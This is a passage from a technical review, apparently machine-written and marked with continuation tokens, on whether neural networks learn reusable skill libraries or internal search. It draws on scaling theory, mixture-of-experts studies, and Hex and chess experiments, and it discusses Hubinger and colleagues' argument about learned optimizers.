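| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

A network that learns the child first has probably found a direct shortcut. The tasks were the same in all three conditions, so how often each task appears can determine whether a network builds on shared parts or learns a separate rule. A library may therefore contain extra entries for common combinations, even when the parts would have been enough.

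The evidence for shortcuts is stronger than the evidence for reuse. Minniti and colleagues found that when child tasks appeared five times as often, treating every task as separate reconstructed the network's loss about twice as accurately as assuming that children depend on parents. At 1.1 times, both methods gave the same result, so the fact that the network learned parents first doesn't show that it used them. In a deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks, frequency explained most of the differences in learning time, and each extra level added only about 14%.

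A hierarchy of skills can also produce the power law that the original theory assumes. Minniti and colleagues expect broad skills, such as identifying a noun phrase, to support many specialised ones, such as fixing an off-by-one error in a loop. Suppose each skill leads to two more specialised skills, and the frequency with which each skill is needed falls by a factor of 2.53 from one level to the next. The number of skills at each level then grows as 2^depth, and their frequency falls as 2.53^−depth. Frequency therefore falls as a power of rank, with an exponent of log 2.53 / log 2 = 1.34, so a = 0.34.

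This version also lets skills differ in size. If the skill of rank k needs parameters in proportion to k^δ, the parameter exponent becomes a/(1+δ). Specialised skills that reuse earlier ones might need fewer parameters, which would make δ negative and the loss fall faster. With a = 0.34 and δ = −0.2, halving the excess loss takes 5.1 times as many parameters, compared with 7.7 times when δ = 0.

In their scaling experiments, the researchers took δ to be zero. The exponents for network size came within 6% of the predictions. The exponents for data were off by up to 27% and changed considerably depending on which part of training they fitted.

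Another of their experiments compares the library needed to write out numbers below a million in English with what a network learns. Minniti and colleagues wrote a program for the task with 20 reusable parts. A transformer trained on 300 examples wrote 84.9% of the test numbers correctly, but only 50.5% of those like 42,017, in which the last three digits form a number below 100. They then trained another transformer both to give the right answers and to match, layer by layer, a network built from the program. The scores rose to 94.7% and 89.9%. Twenty parts can therefore cover nearly a million tasks, but the network learned a less reliable method when trained on the answers alone.

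### The order in which language models learn

If language models also build skills on one another, they should learn the parts of a task before the whole. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, using training checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They used 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals, so "write" becomes "WRITING". For each task, they recorded when a model first exceeded 80% accuracy.

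The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came towards the end. The models came from four families with different training data, so the similarity supports the idea of a common sequence of skills. But the similarity was much weaker when the researchers used the point at which each model reached a given fraction of its own best score.

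In 54 of 76 comparisons, the combination appeared no earlier than either of its parts. It appeared before one part in 19 and before both in three. The usual order fits the idea that models build combinations from parts, but it could also arise if they learned each combination separately, because two steps are usually harder than one. In the exceptions, the models may have used shortcuts like those in the parent-and-child experiment, or the combination may have been easier to recognise from the prompt.

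The study also found signs that combinations share something beyond their parts. To predict how accuracy on a combination would rise during training, the researchers used the learning curves of tasks that the model represents similarly. The predictions were good when these tasks included other combinations, but with simple tasks alone, the average error increased by 0.135 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. The ability to combine skills may therefore be partly a skill of its own. In the quantization model, it would be one more quantum, and a great many tasks would need it.

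### Common positions in board games

A solver can measure how much search each position in a board game requires, which is hard to do for a piece of text. Researchers can therefore compare the positions a network handles best with those that are easy to solve by search. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied AlphaZero networks for Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequencies of positions followed a power law with an exponent between about 0.8 and 1, largely because every game starts from the same position and later positions spread over more and more branches.

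In Connect Four, the networks judged common positions most accurately and generally did worse as positions became rarer. The common positions occur early in the game and are the hardest to solve by search. When positions were ranked from most to least common, the time a conventional solver needed fell exponentially with rank. A network that judged positions by looking ahead should do best late in the game, when few moves remain. The errors look more like those of a network that relies on stored knowledge, acquired in order of frequency.

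The Connect Four networks had only three hidden layers, which left little capacity for search inside the network, and AlphaZero ran a tree search around them, which left little need for it. The result therefore doesn't show that networks in general rely on stored knowledge rather than search.

The networks' loss also rose smoothly with rank, without the sharp boundary between learned and unlearned that the theory implies. Neumann and Gros think this is because board positions aren't independent quanta. That is plausible, since judging a position may take several skills, each of which can help with many other positions.

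Oware and checkers fit the theory even less well, because beyond a certain size larger networks played worse. Players remove pieces from the board in both games, so the same few end positions become very common. In Oware, the larger networks evaluated these endings more accurately than smaller ones did, but openings less accurately. The largest network had learned the openings earlier in training and then partly forgotten them. Neumann and Gros suspect that the networks are less likely to forget the endings because their outcomes are fixed, while the value of an opening changes as play improves.

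In the quantization model, a larger network keeps all the skills of a smaller one and adds more. The Oware networks instead lost useful knowledge while learning about endings, which they hardly needed because AlphaZero's tree search can find the best move in most endings on its own. They learned what was frequent and stable, even where search would have been enough.

### Search as one costly skill

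The quantization model describes a growing library, but it doesn't rule out search. A quantum can be a module that implements an algorithm, so a single quantum could be a search routine that is hard to learn and useful for many kinds of examples.

Combining the power law with the priority rule gives a rough estimate of when a network would learn it. This calculation does not come from either paper. Let an ordinary skill have a complexity of 1 and the search routine a complexity of κ. After the network has learned n ordinary skills, the share of examples that need a missing skill is proportional to n^−a/a. If search could solve a share d of these examples, its priority is proportional to d × n^−a/(aκ). The priority of the next ordinary skill is proportional to n^−(1+a). Search therefore has the higher priority once

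n > aκ/d

The table uses a = 0.34 and assumes search is as hard to learn as 100,000 ordinary skills. In the last column, reuse has made each new skill ten times easier to learn by the time search becomes competitive.

| Share of remaining examples that search could solve (d) | Skills learned before search | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68,000 | 680,000 |
| 20% | 170,000 | 1.7 million |
| 1% | 3.4 million | 34 million |
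| 0% | no limit | no limit |

This reproduces the argument of Hubinger and colleagues within a theory of skills. Each new skill helps with fewer examples than the last, while search helps with a fixed share of everything the library doesn't cover. Reuse delays the point at which search takes priority over new skills. To prevent this altogether, the complexity of the nth skill would have to fall at least as fast as 1/n. Reuse could also lead a network to learn search sooner, because the network might build its search routine partly from skills it already has.

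As with rare tasks in general, d is small if most of the remaining examples depend on missing facts. The priority rule also doesn't account for the possibility that a partly learned search routine is no better than none, in which case gradient descent may never find a complete one. If a network did learn one, it would have less need for the skills that search can replace, and its library would grow mainly by adding facts and skills that search can't supply.

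## Mixture-of-experts networks as skill libraries

A growing library needs more storage, although each task uses only a small part of it. An ordinary, or *dense*, network uses every parameter to process every input, so storing more skills also takes more run-time compute. A *mixture of experts* avoids this. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each input through only a few of them. Many large language models use this design, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

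### From scores to outputs

Besides its attention heads, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, which processes each position in the text separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward part with a set of experts. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, describe the usual procedure for each token:

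- The router multiplies the token's internal numbers, x, by a learned matrix, which gives every expert a score.
- The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and ignores the rest.
- It converts the k scores into weights that add up to 1.
- The k experts process the token, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs.

The layer's output is therefore

y = Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(x), where gᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

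Here sᵢ is an expert's score, Eᵢ(x) is its output, and both sums cover only the chosen experts. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

Suppose each expert has 10 million parameters. A layer with 256 experts stores 2.56 billion parameters, but a token that passes through eight of them uses only 80 million. Doubling the number of experts doubles the storage but hardly changes the computation, since only the router has more to compute. The library view needs storage to grow this way, because it expects stored skills to multiply while each task still uses a few. However, the experts take up memory, and Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026) found in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* that having more experts slightly reduces performance under a fixed memory limit, because it leaves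 less room for depth and width.

There are about 4.1 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose eight experts from 256, and the router makes a new choice in every layer. These sets can't all be counted as learned skills, because a training run of 10 trillion tokens would use at most 2.4% of them in any one layer, even if no set were repeated. An untried set is useful only if its experts' outputs happen to combine into something later layers can use.

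The experts in a set also process the same input in parallel, so eight experts in one layer do not form a sequence in which each skill uses the result of the one before. Only later layers can build on a layer's output, so the number of layers limits how long a sequence can be within one pass through the network.

### Load balancing and shared experts

Left to itself, a router may send nearly all tokens to a few experts and leave the others idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

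penalty = n × Σ fᵢ × pᵢ

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and one expert per token, an even spread gives 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If every token goes to the same expert with certainty, the penalty is 4.

*OLMoE* (2024), which describes an open model of the same name, reports that the penalty improved the model's predictions, but warns that using all experts about equally may stop them from specialising in particular subjects. This effect depends largely on which tokens the penalty covers. Training hardware processes a batch of text in small pieces, and each piece often covers a single subject. If the penalty applies to each piece separately, the router has to spread a page of code over all the experts, so none can specialise in code.

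*Demons in the Detail* (2025) compared this with a penalty calculated over the whole batch, in models with 3.4 to 43 billion parameters. The whole-batch version performed better, and some of its experts handled much more than an even share of the mathematical text. With the narrower penalty, experts hardly specialised by subject. DeepSeek-V3, as described in *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), instead balances the load by adjusting a bias on each expert's score, which keeps the balancing out of the gradient. How much experts specialise therefore depends partly on training settings, which makes it weaker evidence of how the tasks themselves divide into skills.

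Some computations are useful for nearly every token, and storing a copy in each expert would waste space. Designs such as DeepSeekMoE therefore include *shared experts*, which process every token. According to the survey *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026), shared experts hold common skills such as general syntax, while routed experts learn rarer ones. It is unclear how much this helps. Nakamura and colleagues left shared experts out of their models because earlier results were mixed and their own preliminary tests showed no meaningful difference.

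### What experts specialise in

Researchers often measure specialisation by recording which tokens the router sends to each expert. Some have found experts for broad subjects such as biology, while others have found experts for particular tokens or bits of syntax. They disagree even about individual models. The remote-sensing survey reports that Mixtral's experts specialise in language families and code, but *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) cites the same work as evidence that experts specialise in syntax.

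Herbst and colleagues argue that most experts perform narrow operations. For each expert, they found the 20 passages in which it had the largest effect on the network's internal state, and asked a language model to describe the expert's role in one sentence. A second model then used this description to distinguish passages in which the expert was active from those in which it was not. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

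One expert in OLMoE completes chemical and biological word endings such as the "-amine" in "glutamine". Another closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Some experts are extremely specialised, like one in Qwen3 that responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

Herbst and colleagues tested the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts by generating new sentences to match them. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, one expert should become active at "the" and promote "room". The experts were usually among the top eight contributors to the expected word. On sentences meant for other experts, the router didn't select them at all in 80% of cases. But the descriptions come from the passages where each expert has its strongest effect, so they may leave out much of what the expert does elsewhere.

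*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) found much less division of labour in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The same "standing committee" of experts handled most of the processing regardless of subject. The paper measures overlap by dividing the number of experts two subjects share by the number that appear for either. The overall figure was about 0.87 in all three models, roughly what two groups of 15 would score if they had 14 members in common.

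Such figures depend heavily on the comparison. In the same Qwen3 model, *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) found an overlap of 0.60 between the leading experts for different languages, but only 0.19 between those for languages and those for tasks.

### Removing experts

Routing records show which experts process each token, but not whether the output depends on those experts. To find out, researchers have to remove experts and measure how much the model's performance drops.

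Salomone and colleagues did this with Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion per token. Each layer has one shared expert and 128 routed experts, eight of which process each token. They picked families of 16 experts that the router favoured for a given language or subject, and fixed their predictions before removing anything. A family counted as a module if removing it hurt performance on its own subject more than removing 16 random experts would, and hurt performance on every related subject at most a third as much. The table shows how much the loss rose.

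| Family removed | Rise on own subject | Threshold from random removals | Largest rise elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) |

Removing a sixth family of experts, for general reasoning, did no more damage than removing random experts. Only Arabic still passed both tests once the researchers allowed for statistical uncertainty. When they counted solved problems, removing the mathematics experts lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics and 11 on general reasoning, which suggests that mathematics is less separate than it seemed in the table. Those tests had only 25 and 80 questions, respectively. Removing the code experts made the model worse at predicting code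 but did not change how many of 60 programming problems it solved.

Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic stands out because it has its own script and vocabulary, while mathematics, code and general reasoning share machinery. This failure to find separate modules is fairly encouraging for the library view, because a new subject needs fewer new skills if it shares machinery with others.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed single experts at single tokens in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They ranked the active experts by statistics such as how often the router uses each one, then compared the effects of removing the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked. They tried four statistics at five layers in each model, and none of the 60 combinations reliably predicted which removal would do more damage.

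They also removed several experts at once from OLMoE, where eight process each token. In the layers they tested from the first to the tenth, removing seven of the eight raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average, equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct next token by about 8%. In the last layer, it raised the loss by 0.431, equivalent to a 35% cut. They removed experts from only one layer at a time, so other layers could compensate. Even so, if seven of the eight experts make so little difference, most of the 4.1 × 10¹⁴ possible sets of experts in a larger layer are unlikely to do distinct jobs.

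### One expert, many skills

Single facts don't correspond neatly to single experts either. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looked for the experts responsible for particular answers by comparing languages in which a model answered a question correctly with languages in which it did not. Removing these experts made the model fail on the question far more often than removing random ones, but the model still often answered correctly. The paper suggests that one expert may hold several unrelated pieces of knowledge.

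An expert may therefore hold many skills, and a skill may involve several experts in several layers. The developer also sets the number of experts before training, so it is a poor measure of K(N), the number of distinct skills. If the developer split every expert in half and sent each token through twice as many, the number of experts would double, but total storage and computation would stay about the same, and the network wouldn't have twice as many skills.

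Skills may be easier to find at the level of individual neurons. Herbst and colleagues tested how well individual neurons track 58 concepts, and in mixture-of-experts models a single neuron often did nearly as well as a group of neurons. OLMoE, which uses only about 1 billion parameters per token, did better on this test than a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

In his January 2026 essay on the quantization model, Michaud suggests that the limit of these networks depends on which quanta they need at the same time. Suppose a token requires 20 quanta, each in a different expert, and the router can choose eight experts. The token can then use at most eight of the quanta. Grouping quanta that often occur together into the same expert solves this, as long as the groups are stable. If each quantum goes with different partners on different occasions, the network needs duplicates,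 shared experts or more active experts per token. In the library view, reusing skills in many combinations keeps their number low, but that same reuse may also limit how small a part of the library each token can use.

### Phone books and shortest paths

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024), an early study of what experts add, found that they help memorization more than reasoning. Part of the argument is mathematical. Suppose a one-layer network reads a list of a graph's edges and must decide whether a two-step path connects two given points. Attention condenses the list into a vector, and the experts receive only that vector. If it is too narrow to hold the relevant connections, adding more experts cannot recover the missing information.

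The width needed grows almost in proportion to the number of points in the graph. Dividing a dense network's parameters among 64 experts makes the network about eight times narrower, so a network with enough experts fails at a problem the dense network can solve. The proof covers only one-layer networks, and deeper networks can gather the information in stages.

Memorizing arbitrary labels is different, because the router can divide the examples among the experts. A dense network needs about n parameters to memorize n examples, and all of them are active. With √(n/m) experts, a network of width m needs only about √(n × m) active parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a million examples and a width of 100, each of 100 experts handles 10,000 examples, and the network uses tens of thousands of active parameters instead of about a million.

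Experiments showed the same contrast. Jelassi and colleagues trained networks on invented phone books with up to 3 million entries and recorded the largest book that each could recall with at least 90% accuracy. The size of that book depended on total parameters, regardless of how many were active. One mixture of experts with 42 million active parameters beat a dense network with ten times as many. The researchers also trained networks on a million graphs and tested whether they could find the shortest path in new graphs of 50 points. Going from 8 to 64 experts helped little, and accuracy depended mainly on active parameters. The task resembles the route planning that search programs do well, so the extra storage helped least on the kind of task best suited to search.

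The researchers then trained language models on about 65 billion tokens each. Scores on factual questions again followed total parameters, while scores on mathematics and common sense depended more on active ones. But among models that predicted text equally well, mixtures of experts scored about the same as dense models on reasoning and higher on factual questions. Adding experts still improved reasoning less than adding the same number of parameters to a dense network would.

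Reasoning and memorization tasks are hard to separate. *Mixture of Parrots* classifies HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, as reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues classify it as memorization.

### How many experts to leave idle

*Sparsity* usually means the share of experts that a token does not use. With eight active experts out of 256, it is about 97%. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, studied the best sparsity for a fixed amount of training compute, which is approximately

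6 × active parameters × training tokens

A network that uses half as many parameters per token can therefore train on twice as many tokens. With no limit on total size, greater sparsity kept lowering the loss, and the best networks had more total parameters but fewer active ones. When the researchers fixed the total size, smaller networks did best at intermediate sparsity, because extreme sparsity left too little computation for each token. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same trends in its own training runs of networks without a size limit.

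Abnar and colleagues found that loss predicted scores on tests of world knowledge and common sense regardless of sparsity. But on reading comprehension tests, sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss.

Nakamura and colleagues varied the design more widely, training networks with 8 to 256 experts per layer, 2 to 16 of them active, on 125 billion tokens. Adding experts steadily improved scores on trivia questions, but scores on school mathematics problems rose and then fell, even though the training loss was still improving. Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion parameters in total. At the same ratio, networks with more active experts did better. Denser networks also did better on programming tests once the number of active parameters was large.

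Neither reinforcement learning nor taking the most common of 128 answers removed the decline in mathematics, though both raised scores overall. Nakamura and colleagues give two reasons for the decline: reasoning needs more computation per token, and adding experts leaves each one with fewer examples. With eight of 16 experts active, each expert trains on half the tokens on average, or 62.5 billion. With eight of 256, it trains on about 3.9 billion. They acknowledge that more training data might therefore make sparser networks best for reasoning too.

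Repeating the same data is a poor substitute for new data. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the total number of training tokens fixed and repeated smaller and smaller sets of text. Dense networks with 80 million active parameters could train on the same text eight times with little harm. Mixtures of experts with the same number of active parameters began to perform worse at four repetitions, and were worse than dense networks at 32. The damage depended on total parameters, much as phone-book capacity did.

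Jha and colleagues found that routers settle early in training, so each expert keeps receiving nearly the same small subset of tokens. The more the experts specialized, the more the network overfitted to the repeated text. Strong dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, let mixtures of experts beat dense networks even after more than 64 repetitions, but they still did not match training on fresh text. A large library can therefore fill up with memorized examples if each part gets too little data or data that is too repetitive.

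### Passing through the experts again

The contrast between memorization and reasoning also depends on what researchers hold constant. Jelassi and colleagues compared networks with equal total parameters. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) compared networks with equal training compute and found that experts did help reasoning. Mixtures with 0.3 billion active parameters, and at least eight times as many experts as each token used, beat a dense model with 1 billion parameters on both reasoning tests and the overall average.

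Chen and colleagues also separated storage from the number of steps a network can take. Their *looped* models send each token through the same middle layers several times, which adds steps without adding parameters. The router can choose different experts on each pass. They trained a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters (0.3 billion active) and an ordinary mixture of experts with 2.9 billion (0.6 billion active), using about the same compute for each. The table gives percentage scores on school mathematics (GSM8K), a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) and trivia questions.

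| Model | Passes | Run-time compute | Mathematics | Reasoning | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2.9 billion | 1 | 1.0 | 42.9 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Looped, 1.3 billion | 1 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| Looped, 1.3 billion | 2 | 0.8 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 24.1 |
| Looped, 1.3 billion | 3 | 1.1 | 41.0 | 30.1 | 25.6 |
| Looped, 1.3 billion | 5 | 1.8 | 41.2 | 31.8 | 27.0 |

With three passes, the smaller model nearly matched the larger one in mathematics and slightly outscored it in reasoning. It remained well behind on trivia, because more passes can't supply a fact the network never stored. Its scores with one pass probably understate what a network of that size can do, because it was trained with several.

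Each additional pass brought a smaller gain, and the researchers' fitted formula approaches a ceiling. A network with more experts has a higher ceiling and needs more passes to approach it. Storage and extra steps therefore seem to complement each other, as they did in DreamCoder.

Looping also lets a network reuse one stored copy of a skill at several steps. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own experts, so a skill that a task needs both early and late may have to be stored twice. The parity networks of Abedsoltan and colleagues seemed to have this problem, since they learned each operation separately for each step.

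A model can also take more steps by writing out its reasoning, and Abnar and colleagues found that this helped mixtures of experts more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. Adding experts lets a model store more with little extra computation, but it doesn't shorten a calculation in which each step depends on the last. A larger library can shorten such a calculation only if it contains skills that do several steps at once.

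## Scaling behaviour that would favour each picture

Researchers can learn something about how a network solves its tasks by separately varying its storage, its run-time steps, the number of tasks, and their frequency. The table gives the expected results for four kinds of model. N is again the number of tasks, and K(N) is the number of distinct skills they need.

| Measurement | Separate rules | Reusable library | Search | Library and search together | Do library and search differ? |
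|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters needed for fixed accuracy as N grows | Rise in proportion to N | Rise with K(N), plus any stored recipes | Nearly flat, plus facts about the world | Rise more slowly than for a library alone | Hardly |
| Training examples per new task | As many as for the first task | Few, if the skills exist | Few or none, if the input states the goal | Few or none | No |
| Accuracy on unseen combinations | Chance | High, if training mixed the skills widely | High, until there are too many options to compare | High | No |
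| Dependence on task frequency | Strong | Weak for tasks, strong for skills | Weak for tasks, strong for facts | Weak for tasks | Hardly |
| Gain from extra run-time compute | None | None once every step has run | Continues, with diminishing returns | Continues, but shrinks as the library improves | Yes |
| New goal in a familiar environment | Fails | Succeeds only if existing skills fit the goal | Adapts, if the goal is an input | Adapts, fastest where skills fit | Yes |

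Good accuracy on unseen combinations counts against separate rules, but it doesn't distinguish a library from search. A network could pass such a test by joining stored skills or by trying combinations until one fits. Slow growth in parameters doesn't distinguish the two either.

Run-time compute distinguishes the two pictures more clearly. A library that has finished a four-step task gains nothing from a fifth step, while search can use the extra time to examine another option. But a model can also improve by answering several times and taking the most common answer. If each answer is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. Voting compares answers without scoring them against a goal, so it is at most a very weak form of search.

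Failure on a new goal doesn't show that a model isn't searching. Its search procedure could have a built-in goal and keep pursuing it, like the imagined maze model that had learned to seek red things.

### Training compute and search in Hex

The cleanest measurement of how training and run-time compute substitute for each other comes from Hex, a two-player game in which each player places tokens to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots of them. Jones then had snapshots trained on the largest board play with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. At the same playing strength, a tenfold increase in training compute cut the run-time compute needed by a factor of about 15, until the tree had shrunk to a single position.

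Jones had expected improving play to take much less compute at run time than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. The paper's explanation is that a search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve play across all positions. Hubinger and colleagues make the same contrast when they divide training effort by N.

The exchange rate also implies a way to divide a total budget, although Jones doesn't calculate it. Let T be the training compute and r the run-time compute per move. Since log 15 / log 10 = 1.18, r is proportional to T^−1.18 at a fixed strength. A player that will make Q moves uses T + Q × r in all, and this is lowest when

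T = 1.18 × Q × r

so training should take about 54% of the total. If the player has to make a hundred times as many moves, it is worth spending about eight times as much on training, and the search per move can then shrink to a twelfth. Heavy use therefore favours stored knowledge even if the game never changes.

Going from an 8 × 8 board to a 9 × 9 board adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty or hold either player's token, so the number of possible arrangements grows by a factor of up to 3¹⁷, or about 129 million. The compute needed for perfect play grew only sevenfold with each increase in board size, so the networks must have exploited regularities that many positions share rather than learned a separate rule for each position. They could have done this with reusable skills, better search, or both, because Jones measured this growth with a 64-position search tree in use.

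Another of Jones's findings is just as ambiguous. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the time. The same win rate occurs in a toy game in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. Jones suggests that each player might have a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, though the match could be a coincidence. That pool might be a library, but drawing more numbers and keeping the best is also the simplest kind of search.

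### Chess without a tree search

In chess, researchers have tried to move nearly all the search into training. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used the engine Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in about 530 million positions from human games. This took the equivalent of 8,864 days of engine time. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the scores.

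The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 in a tournament against other programs. These are Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten points out of eleven. In the tournament, Stockfish was rated 2711 with the thinking time used to make the training data and 2935 with 1.5 seconds per position. Leela Chess Zero's network was rated 2292 when it played its top-ranked move without searching and 2858 when it searched 400 positions.

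Larger networks played better, but the gains were modest. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling the size from there added another 40. Ruoss and colleagues also compared networks of different depths with the same number of parameters, because extra layers might let a network carry out more search steps. Puzzle accuracy rose from 55% with two layers to 81% with 16, then fell to 80% with 32. The deeper networks were also narrower, so the plateau doesn't show that further steps would be useless.

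The network described as playing "without explicit search" does search one move deep under this report's definition, because it scores each legal move separately, about 30 in a typical position, and the program plays the one with the highest score. This search seems to contribute fairly little. In *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), a newer Leela network rated 2374 when it chose a move in a single pass and 2466 when it compared the positions that each legal move would lead to, which took about 20 times the computation.

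The older 270-million-parameter network had a rating of 2299, so the new one was stronger in a single pass while using about a 56th of the computation. Much of the improvement came from a design suited to the geometry of the board. If ratings carried over exactly between the two tournaments, the better version would still be about 390 points behind Leela with 400 searches and 470 behind Stockfish with 1.5 seconds.

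Engines that search have improved as well. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on the Computer Chess Rating Lists. Those ratings use a different scale from the searchless networks' ratings, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. Even the same network can get very different ratings against different opponents, such as 2895 and 2299. Partly for this reason, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid calling such networks "grandmaster". They also note that nobody has tested one in games with classical time limits.

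Better stored knowledge also makes search stronger. The full Leela engine played over 100 points stronger with Monroe and colleagues' network than with an older one. The same change had added 278 points in single-pass play, so search had already been making up for part of the older network's weakness.

### How far search can replace knowledge

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) measured the benefit of search with the network held fixed. Braun trained a network with 6.3 million parameters through self-play for two and a half days on eight graphics cards, then tested it at five levels of search. Braun also trained a network about 13 times smaller on positions from self-play and tested it at the two deepest levels.

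| Searches per move | 6.3 million parameters | 0.47 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | not tested |
| 100 | 2,456 | not tested |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | not tested |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 2,697 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 2,873 |

Search added nearly 1,600 points without any further training. Going from 100 to 1,000 searches added 469 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added 137. This pattern matches the table's prediction for a system that combines stored knowledge with search.

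The smaller network with 100,000 searches rated slightly below the larger one with 1,000, so a hundred times more search did not clearly make up for having a thirteenth of the parameters. Less extra search was needed in an earlier comparison at shallow depth, where another small network needed 850 searches to match a larger one with 64, or about 13 times as many. But that small network ran only about three times as fast as the larger one, and with three times as many searches it still trailed by 166 points.

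In Hex, search and training could replace each other at a steady rate over the range Jones tested. Braun's results suggest that the rate worsens when a small network has to support a deep search. If the network consistently misjudges a kind of position, examining more such positions repeats the mistake.

These studies measure a tree search that programmers built around a network. They show what run-time comparison can add to stored knowledge, but they can't show which method a network would learn through gradient descent alone. They also test one game at a time, so none of them varies the number of unrelated tasks.

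### Changing the set-up and the goal

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to copy Stockfish's best moves in ordinary chess, then entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in ordinary chess. In Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start and which it had not been trained on, it fell to fifth, although over 99% of its moves were legal.

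Against players on Lichess, the network did as well in Chess960 (rated 1571) as in ordinary chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people are also weaker in unfamiliar set-ups because they depend on patterns and memorised openings, while Stockfish searches for the best move as usual. If so, the network's weaker results against Stockfish in Chess960 are what we would expect from a library whose skills only partly carry over.

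The network also played Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every pawn rather than by checkmate. The network retained the rules of movement better than good strategy. It made legal moves 97% of the time, but it finished last in this tournament and lost 205 of its 250 games as Black.

That result is weak evidence for a library because nothing in the network's input indicated that the goal had changed. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde either, so the researchers used another version whose programmers had built in the new rules. A position with 36 pawns is also very unfamiliar, so the test can't separate the effect of the new goal from that of the new position. A fair test would state the goal in the input and keep the positions familiar.

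### Search in written steps

Reasoning models complicate the comparison because they can search in their written output. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines search as a process in which both the next step and the time to stop depend on earlier results. A standard transformer can't extend a single pass in response to earlier results, but a model that writes out its steps can read them back and decide whether to continue.

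Each step in such a process can be a plain heuristic. Suppose a model has to find the whole number whose square is 1,369, and it has learned four rules:

- If there is no guess yet, write a round number and its square.
- If the last square was too small, write a larger guess and its square.
- If the last square was too large, write a smaller guess and its square.
- If the last square matches, stop.

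The model might write 30 and its square, 900, then 40 and 1,600, 35 and 1,225, and finally 37 and 1,369. Although none of the rules compares alternatives, the process as a whole is search, because it constructs candidates, tests them against a goal and returns one that succeeds.

Hubinger and colleagues asked whether the network itself would become an optimizer. In this example, the optimizer is the network plus its text, so the network could contain a library of heuristics while the system as a whole searches. Their argument about diverse tasks could then hold for the system but not for the network itself. Training would only have to teach a few general skills, such as proposing an answer, checking it and going back, while the text provides the memory and the extra steps. In the budget model, this would make f(x), the amount of training that search requires, much smaller than for a network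 that has to do everything in one pass.

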